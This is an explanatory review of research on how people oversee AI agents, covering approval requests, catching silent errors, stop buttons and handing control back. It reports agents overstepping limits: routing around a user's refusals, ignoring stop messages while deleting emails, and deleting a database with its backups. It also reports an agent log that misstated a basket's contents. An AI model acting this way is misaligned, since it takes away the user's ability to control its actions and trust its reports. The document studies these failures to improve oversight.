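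Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on measurements of people. They also all rest on the same 125 actions, which Turan chose to be hard and labelled alone. The model shows that extra requests can do harm if people tire this way, but a developer can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

Grouping requests would help under this model. Suppose an agent asks for approval to move each of 200 files and then to permanently delete a folder. The deletion would be the 201st request, and the person would have a 20% chance of catching a mistake. If the agent instead asked once about the whole list of moves, the deletion would be the second request.

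### Evidence from people approving commands

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Some of the difference may arise because people reject plans in order to improve them, while routine commands leave little to improve.

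A better test is whether people catch a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

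This fits Turan's assumption that people get worse, but Turan's reviewer catches everything at the start, while these testers caught 17%, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, where they had little to lose. People who saw 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness, such as working faster.

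Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so in this experiment also having a person approve every command would have added almost nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that works without interruption. The comparison is also weak evidence about mistakes that only the user could recognise. A classifier can detect that a command deletes 200 files, but it may be unable to detect that one of them is the only copy of a contract.

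People did much better in a browser game where players approve or reject an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, and 35.0% of the commands that read passwords or went beyond the task in some other way.

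The harmful command players approved most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. The name looks routine, but the command runs whatever script the project's settings contain. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history showed this just above the request, so most players either didn't read it or didn't understand it. Players also rejected many safe commands. For example, 45% blocked one that clears a folder of files the computer can easily rebuild.

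The game can't be used to estimate how often people miss threats at work, because about 34% of its commands were threats and the players knew to look for them. The players had also chosen to take part, and they were under time pressure. The differences between commands are more informative, and suggest that people can recognise a deletion when it is explicit in the text but often miss damage that is not. An approval prompt that shows "This will send data to an outside server" would probably work better than one that shows only the command.

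### Why fewer requests may not be enough

Yan tested whether fewer requests would help people catch more mistakes, as they should if fatigue were the whole problem. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another left the decisions to a model. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

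The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who reviewed each action. People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 themselves.

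Perhaps some participants assumed their rules had already covered the dangerous cases. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't contradict the evidence on fatigue. But it shows that people approve actions they never asked for even when they see only about ten requests. Their reluctance to choose "never" also gives developers a reason to set a few firm limits themselves, as Anthropic does for sending data outside.

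Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software professionals how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

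They reported being more careful about deletion. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they are less likely to allow a deletion than other actions. Another 23% said they would never allow one. One interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete the computer's main drive, and prefers to delete things by hand. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that people may read requests less carefully than they say.

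Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in the request whether they can undo the action, and how. "Move 200 files to the bin, where you can restore them for 30 days" should look different from "Permanently delete 200 files". If both appear in the same grey box with an "Approve" button, people get used to clicking it on harmless requests and may then approve a permanent deletion out of habit.

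### What happens after "no"

A rejection can also fail to protect the user. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents often try another approach when someone blocks an action, which is useful if the new one is safer. But an agent denied permission to delete the project files could overwrite them with empty ones, and the user would still lose them.

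Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. The gate could offer "Don't run this command" and "Don't remove these files by any method". If the user chose the second, the program would have to check later actions against it. This is harder than blocking one command because the program has to recognise every way the files could be lost.

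### Testing whether a gate works

A log full of approvals doesn't show whether anyone read the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Anthropic did much the same in its experiment with paid testers, and a company could do it with its own staff. The gate would occasionally show a request to delete something important, with no real command behind it. If people approve it, the company learns that its gate isn't working before it loses any files.

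## Whether users notice mistakes in time to correct them

An agent waits for the user at an approval gate, but most of its steps have no gate, partly because too many requests lead to approval fatigue. The user has to spot mistakes in those steps while the agent keeps working. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have started to measure how often people succeed.

### Four steps to a timely correction

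A user corrects a mistake in time only if four things happen in order:

| Step | In the file example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is visible | The trace says that "old" means "not opened since last December" | The trace says only "Clearing out old files" |
| The user looks | The user reads that line | The user is writing an email in another window |
| The user recognises the mistake | "I meant files from finished projects" | The line looks sensible |
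| The user acts before the effect is fixed | The user stops the agent before it deletes anything | The files have already gone |

An accurate announcement makes the mistake visible but can still come too late. Suppose the agent writes "Permanently deleting 200 files that nobody has opened since last December", and the user is working in another window. The times below are invented:

| Seconds after the announcement | Event |
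|---|---|
| 1 | The delete command starts |
| 3 | The last file is gone |
| 8 | The user looks at the trace |
| 14 | The user realises that the agent has misread "old" |
| 16 | The user presses "Stop" |

The agent told the truth and the user responded quickly, but the correction came 13 seconds too late. Counting from the moment the mistake becomes visible, a correction works if

time to look + time to recognise + time to act < time until the effect is fixed

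Here the left side is 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 seconds and the right side is 3. A 20-second pause before the command would have saved this user's files, but it would not have helped someone who was away in an hour-long meeting. If the agent had deleted the files one at a time, at half a second each, the user would have lost only 30 of the 200.

Many products offer the user little more than a stop button. Data & Society points out that a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the person is able to act and whether an effective action is still available. Being able to act depends on things like permissions, skill and a correct understanding of the situation. In the example, the user was able to act at second 16 and the button still worked, but there was nothing left to stop.

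The four steps also give a fairer way to judge a user's supervision than counting how often they get involved. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording whether people detect a problem, interrupt or reverse the AI's work, and take back control when needed. By this measure, someone who delegates a whole file task but stops the agent just before a bad deletion may have supervised it better than someone who approved 200 separate moves without reading them.

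### Preventing mistakes compared with catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four strategies in a study where 48 people supervised agents on the live web. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely the user stayed involved.

The choice among the four strategies affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's success in stopping a problematic action to the same degree once it was visible.

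Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of 100 runs and users catch 40% of these mistakes, so 12 get through. If a plan halves the number of mistakes and users still catch 40%, only 6 get through. A developer who looked only at the final results might conclude that the plan had made users more watchful, even though they caught the same share of mistakes as before.

A plan also can't prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw when approving it. If the agent comes across signed contracts that the plan doesn't mention, the user is in much the same position as someone who never saw a plan. Chen and colleagues concluded from participants' accounts that whether people stepped in depended partly on which controls they had, and partly on whether a risky moment stood out during the run as one that needed their judgement. A live view shows every click, but a click that accepts a contract can look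 just like one that closes an advertisement.

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who could edit plans were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. This finding and the benefit of planning could both hold if a plan helps mainly by keeping the agent on course, even when the user barely reads it.

### What people look at while an agent works

People who watch an agent tend to look where it is working. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors. One site slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, and another had a box already ticked to share the visitor's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause to inspect or skip if they disagreed with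 what Operator was doing. Nobody told them beforehand that the study was about manipulation.

Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but this count includes four tasks in which everyone avoided it either way. In the other twelve, people did better when supervising in ten and worse in two. Some of the gains were large. The share who avoided the ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided buying the extra item rose from 70% to 100%.

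Operator may deserve much of the credit, because the comparison is with people working alone and not with the agent working alone. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised participants did worst in exactly those five:

| Manipulation | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
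|---|---|---|
| Making an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguising relevant information | 20% | 33% |
| Pressing people to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Ticking a box in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Wording a question confusingly | 46% | 82% |

In each of the other 11 tasks, at least 90% of supervised participants avoided the manipulation. Participants therefore did best on tasks where the agent could avoid it without their help. The researchers report that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but in tasks like the first two, most still didn't recognise the problem. One participant who saw the account page while working alone thought it was normal for a website to require registration before posting.

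Watching the agent also narrowed people's view of the page. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked. One said the agent had clicked on an item for them and they "did not even see other ones". The screen was split between Operator's written plan and its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

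A file agent could cause the same problem with a helpful display. If it highlights the 200 files it has selected out of 640, the user will probably check those 200 for anything that should stay and may never look through the other 440 for old files the agent missed.

People often ended a run when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This was a sensible defence that didn't require them to understand the trick, but it was easy in the experiment, where they lost nothing by skipping a recording. At work, they would have had to finish the job themselves. People also can't be relied on to catch deliberate attacks, since *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) found that many of the web attacks that mislead agents also mislead people.

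### Wrong answers from a reasonable-looking process

An agent can take all the right steps and still get one detail wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well users find such errors. The participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Eight took part in both of the first two studies.

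In one study, participants imagined returning to a task that an agent had just finished, and had to judge whether its answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries beside the full trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary described the answer and the process in a short text, with phrases that linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each marked as met or not, and the assumptions the agent had made.

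| Summary | Correct verdict on wrong answers | Correct verdict on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

When people accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the process looked reasonable. One person wrote that the agent had done roughly what they would have done. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. A flowchart makes overreliance more likely because it leaves out the details that contain the error. For the project files, a flowchart might read "List files → sort by date → move old files to Archive", which looks right to almost anyone, whatever they mean by "old". The specification would include the line "Assumed that a file is old if nobody has opened it since last December",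 which a user can disagree with.

The gap between 39% and 65% is uncertain because it comes from 9 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, and each kind of summary had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. People with the specification took about two minutes longer than people with the flowchart. Some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often.

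Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace, and tested it against the standard display on 12 new people. This time both displays covered the same tasks:

| Measure | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
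| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy was two more correct verdicts out of 48. The time saving was larger but could still be due to chance in such a small study. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a user who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again.

The researchers suspect the green ticks beside the requirements. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface still showed a tick. An interface should show "Signed contracts left in place ✓" only if a program has compared the contracts in the folder before and after the move. If the only evidence is the agent's statement, the interface should make that clear.

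Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. People would probably catch fewer errors in everyday use, where redoing the task defeats the purpose of having an agent.

### Errors that pass every check

The hardest mistakes to notice are silent errors, which produce no warning or failed check, so the result looks finished and correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice such errors by planting them in a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for two rounds of three short programming tasks. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a silent error, and one had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants couldn't finish a task until its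 checks passed. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a cancelled charge would have revealed the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

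Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there was a usable result. Logs of their tests, edits and messages to the agent show where they stopped in the other 43 cases:

| Where checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the error | 5 |
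| Produced a result that revealed the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In all but six of the 71 cases, people did more than the study required. Most failures came from looking in the wrong place. One participant avoided this by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike. When the participant tested that, the code failed.

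Users may feel that general checks are enough. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the error, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. Asking users "Are you sure?" before they accept an agent's work would have stopped few of these mistakes.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught an error, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other. Ten of them said they had been more thorough on the task where they caught the error, and only one said the opposite. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the code. But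 they also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they caught the error, which could mean they were reading or thinking. A system that treats a lack of clicks and keystrokes as a sign of inattention might therefore interrupt the people who are checking most carefully.

Skill at the task seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did. If this holds elsewhere, someone who has managed a shared folder for years will be better able to catch a file agent's mistakes than someone who has merely used many agents.

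Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task but only 8% of those in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which errors the researchers planted. The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake. But they had been warned about the limits of the checks, and users of real products often aren't.

### How long a warning lasts

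People often say that a visible failure makes them more careful. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their main experiment said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested how long this effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to make people relax again, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

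The comparison is also less clear than it looks. People fixed about 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round, so the 50% just after a failure is only a modest improvement. Most of the contrast comes from the very low rate after a correct task, which a larger study might show was partly due to chance.

The effect of feedback on finished work may last longer. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed, and some learned that they had missed an error. They then fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. About 92% of cases in both rounds included some extra checking, but in the second round the checks were better aimed and participants read the results more accurately. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group without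 feedback.

Their confidence fell only from 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5, which suggests that people can learn what to test without learning to doubt a result that looks right. For a file agent, a monthly report such as "You restored 14 of the 200 files I archived, and all 14 were contracts" might help users learn which archived files to check.

### Noticing a mistake and leaving it

Some people recognise a mistake and still don't correct it. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used Magentic-UI for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

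Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A third, who was collecting recipes, saw that the agent had found five of the six and thought that was good enough. That last decision was reasonable, since the missing recipe might not have been worth another few minutes. Counting every uncorrected error as a failure of oversight therefore overstates the problem somewhat.

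Correcting a mistake is harder when the only options are to stop the agent or let it continue. Several participants wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and rerun the task from there. Others wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. In the file example, a user who notices that the agent has misread "old" may not want to stop the whole job. If the interface lets them change the definition and keep the rest of the work, they have less reason to ignore the mistake.

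Users can also miss a mistake because they rely on the agent's account of what it did. One Magentic-UI user ordered a pizza and two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The user checked the log and believed it, although the live browser view showed only two items.

### Do people get worse at supervising agents?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that using agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, and that current products make this worse. People soon stop checking a system that usually gets things right, which researchers call automation complacency. Over months or years, they also lose practice at work they no longer do themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

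The paper adds that unnoticed mistakes could also make agents worse, because developers commonly train models on people's feedback. If users unknowingly approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

Data & Society agrees that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Samir Passi helped write both works, so they are not independent. He also worked on the interviews with 17 developers that the pessimistic paper uses as evidence. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which can let silent errors go unnoticed.

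A more reliable agent can make its users less watchful and still leave fewer mistakes uncorrected. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 tasks and an alert user catches 60% of them, so 40 get through. A better agent makes mistakes in only 20 tasks, and its complacent user catches 20% of them, so 16 get through. But the better agent can do more harm overall if people respond by giving it riskier work, such as permanent deletions where they once allowed only moves.

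The evidence for quick complacency is fairly good, including the possible drop after a single correct task and the paid testers who rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, one person described checking a system at first, then deciding to "let it do it" once it was doing a good job. The evidence that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. The pessimistic paper cites early work that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, along with research on other kinds of automation and self-reports. None of the experiments with agents described here followed anyone for longer than a session, so they can't show whether months of use make people worse at catching errors.

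On a more hopeful reading, people respond when something shows them where to look. Participants fixed more silent errors after seeing which solutions had failed. They praised the lists of assumptions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, and two used them to find errors. The pessimists don't really dispute this, and they recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training to recognise fatigue, and a rota so nobody supervises for too long.

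The disagreement is about how much a cue helps. Operator's requests for confirmation got people to look, but three-quarters still didn't realise they could refuse to create an account. The failed checks in the coding experiment came with a comment that named the error, so participants didn't have to find it themselves. The tasks were very different, and no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of cue directly. Still, "12 of these files are contracts signed this year. Archive them too?" will probably help more than "Archive 200 files?", because it shows the user the possible mistake.

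An agent can give such a warning only if it, or a program checking its work, has detected the problem. Neither will have detected a silent error, but the interface can still show what nobody has checked, as the example display for the SAT model did with links from outside the drive. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools highlight requirements no test has covered. The user then knows what is left to check and can check it while the files still exist.

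## Taking over from the agent and handing control back

A user who spots a mistake in time still has to stop the agent, fix the mistake and let the agent resume. Suppose the agent has moved 120 of the 200 old project files to the "Archive" folder when the user sees that it has just moved a signed contract. The user wants to put the contracts back and then let the agent finish the job.

### Four kinds of control

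| Control | What happens | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits and keeps its place in the task | The user, the agent or a program that monitors it |
| Stop | The run ends | The user, the agent or a program that monitors it |
| Takeover | The user works directly on the files or in the agent's browser | The user, sometimes at the agent's request |
| Handback | The agent continues from where the user left off | Normally only the user |

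Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and similarly distinguished interrupting an agent, by pausing or stopping it, from taking over. An agent might ask the user to take over to type a password. Users may also plan a takeover in advance, for example by letting the agent fill a shopping basket and then making the payment themselves. In their study of manipulative websites, Tang and colleagues found that people would let an agent search and type for them but didn't want it to make payments, because they feared it would overspend.

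Only the user knows when they have finished. An agent shouldn't resume just because the mouse has stopped moving, since the user might be reading a contract.

For the project files, a complete transfer has five steps:

1. The user presses "Pause" and the agent halts.
2. The interface shows where the task stands: 120 files moved, 80 to go, none half-moved. If the agent asked for the takeover, it also gives the reason.
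3. The user moves 12 contracts back and renames the archive folder "Archive 2026".
4. The user presses "Continue".
5. The agent checks what has changed, updates its plan and resumes.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* documents how such transfers fail. It sorts 695 reported incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can count under several kinds. These five are the most relevant here:

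| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of which the agent was working largely on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The user sees the problem but has no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| The user tries to stop the agent or take over, and fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or put right the result | 42 | 20 |

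The counts cover only publicly recorded incidents, so they can't show how common each failure is. Many of the other incidents involved chatbots or voice assistants, such as a smart speaker in Germany that played loud music at 2 a.m. until the police unplugged it.

### Bringing the agent to a halt

Feng and colleagues point out that an interrupted agent could either abort at once or finish its current step. To move a file to another drive, a program copies it and then deletes the original. If it aborts during the copying, it may leave an incomplete file on the new drive, and if it aborts just afterwards, it leaves two copies. Finishing the current file usually takes only a moment and avoids both problems. But if the current step is a command that permanently deletes 200 files, the agent should abort immediately, even if this leaves the folder in a mess.

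A stop button also has to interrupt commands that are already running. If it only prevents the model from choosing another action, a deletion that has already started will continue.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a safety researcher whose agent kept deleting emails after she sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. She had to get to her computer to shut the program down, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. A stop button should therefore act directly on the program that runs the agent, without relying on the model to obey a message. It should also work from any device the user can instruct the agent from.

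Even a working stop button can't undo what a program has already set in motion outside the computer. At an Australian telecommunications company, a program kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and halting it did not recall those already on their way. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. A stop button would not have helped there. The company needed a safeguard in place before the command ran, such as an approval gate or permissions that kept the agent from deleting backups.

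### Catching up before acting

Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching, which automation researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People lose situation awareness when they go from doing the work to watching it, and they need time to regain that awareness before they can act well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to users of AI agents, who have little to do for long periods and then have to concentrate hard at short notice.

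*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car while the driver supervises. The driver had used the system regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

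Someone using a software agent usually has more time than that driver, because the agent can be paused. The user can take five minutes to look through the folder before changing anything. This doesn't work if the situation keeps changing, as when a website holds a flight price for only ten minutes or colleagues are editing the same files.

*Sidekick* describes a system to help people catch up. Its designers first surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three experts on computer-use agents. People returning to a tool after a long wait often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to work out what had happened. One person kept checking progress to avoid losing their flow.

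While the user does other work, Sidekick shows the agent's state in a small coloured window. It turns yellow after more than three consecutive errors and orange after more than six. After more than eight, it turns red and Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick plays a spoken summary with screenshots of the main actions, and the agent stays paused until the summary ends.

In a test, 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better with Sidekick than with text updates, mainly because the spreadsheets were better. Sidekick differed from the text displays in several ways, so it's unclear how much the pause contributed. To choose the window's colour, a language model compares screenshots from before and after each action and judges whether the action achieved its aim. If the agent has misread "old", every action can succeed and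 the window may stay green.

A related experiment suggests what a summary for someone taking over should contain, although the successors were other agents. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 programming tasks and had a second agent continue. The second agent always got the half-finished files. In some runs it also got the first agent's full log, a written summary, or notes with fixed headings. The table shows the results when both agents used the same model, Qwen:

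| What the second agent received | Median number of actions and results before it finished | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

The extra context also reduced the work by 20% to 58% when either of two other models took over. Without it, the second agent had to rediscover what the first had changed and tested.

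The full log saved the most work, but a person couldn't use it in the same way, because the starting prompt with the log had a median length of 87,000 characters, or about an hour's reading. With the structured notes, the median was about 10,000. The headings in those notes would suit people too: what changed, what the agent checked, what is still uncertain, what the successor should verify and what may need undoing. For the project files, the notes might read: "Moved 120 files and checked that all 120 arrived. Not sure whether signed contracts should stay. Thirty of the moved files are shared with colleagues."

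Notes can also mislead. With one model, the second agent solved slightly fewer of the unfinished tasks when it had notes than when it had only the files. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can leave out crucial evidence and that a successor may trust them too much. A user taking over should therefore be able to open the folder and check the notes against the files.

### Whether to step in at once

Agents correct some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that, without help, they recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web.

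A user who sees an agent open the wrong menu may therefore save effort by waiting briefly before stepping in. At least half of the desktop recoveries took two steps or fewer, so agents took longer than that to recover from at most 27.4% of all errors. If an agent hasn't recovered after two steps, the chance that it still will is at most 27.4 / 72.6, or about 38%. On the web, the chance after three steps is at most about 20%.

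These figures describe errors that the agent had a chance to correct. They don't justify waiting to take over when the next step would send an email or delete a folder. An agent is also unlikely to correct a misreading of the user's request, because nothing on the screen conflicts with its interpretation.

### When and why people took over

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people share web tasks with an agent. Its dataset, CowCorpus, covers 20 people who each did 20 tasks. The researchers set half of the tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the rest. The agent ran in a browser extension that highlighted each action the agent proposed. Participants could let the agent continue, pause it, or take over and use the page themselves.

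The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human total looks too high, because the paper's own averages (1.6 human steps per set task and 0.9 per chosen task) imply only about 500. On the set tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the user for 24. Those 24 seconds don't measure how long users needed to understand the situation before acting. Users were also following the agent as it worked, so someone returning from another window would probably need longer.

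People gave three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck. In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- The agent's choices didn't match the user's preferences. Some people realised they had a preference only when they saw the agent go against it, for example by choosing the wrong brand of toothpaste.
- The website was too difficult for the agent, perhaps because of a complicated menu or a test designed to keep programs out. Some people also took over before anything had gone wrong, to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo.

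Huq and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and how often they handed control back:

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | Whether they handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Now and then | Earlier | Usually |

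The handback rate is the share of a user's interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. If someone steps in four times and the agent continues after three of them, the rate is 75%. An intervention counts as a handback even if the agent's next action undoes the user's work. Taking over for the last click of a task doesn't count as one, because the agent has nothing left to do. This may partly explain why people who stepped in late had low rates.

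The researchers set the grouping program to find four groups and studied only 20 people in their twenties, so other users may not divide up this way. Still, the differences suggest that one set of controls won't suit everyone. Someone who takes over to finish the job needs to know what is left to do, while someone who steps in briefly needs the agent to pick up their changes.

### Predicting when a user will step in

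Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict these interventions, so that an agent could pause at the right moment without asking at every step. The models used the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action to predict at each step whether the user would step in. Users had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data.

The best trained model, based on Gemma 27B, was 85.3% accurate at predicting whether a user would intervene at a given step. Always predicting no intervention would have been equally accurate, because users left the agent alone at most steps. The reported rates imply that the trained model predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. The paper's headline gain of about 61 percentage points in accuracy is over the untrained version of the same model, which predicted an intervention at nearly every step.

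Since accuracy is a poor measure here, the researchers devised a score for timing:

score = σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each d is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the real intervention. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. With one false alarm, the score is 0.94 if it came one step early, 0.75 if two steps early and 0.14 if four steps early, so a slightly early question lowers the score only a little.

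The printed formula would give 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention, but the paper reports 0, so the actual calculation must treat missed interventions differently. The trained Gemma model averaged 0.303, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.293 with no special training.

Huq and colleagues then built a predictor into the web agent and asked 16 people to rate it, four from the original study and 12 new ones. The latest version of the paper reports that their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of the original agent, while an earlier version gave 26.5%. The researchers did not assign people to the two agents at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gain.

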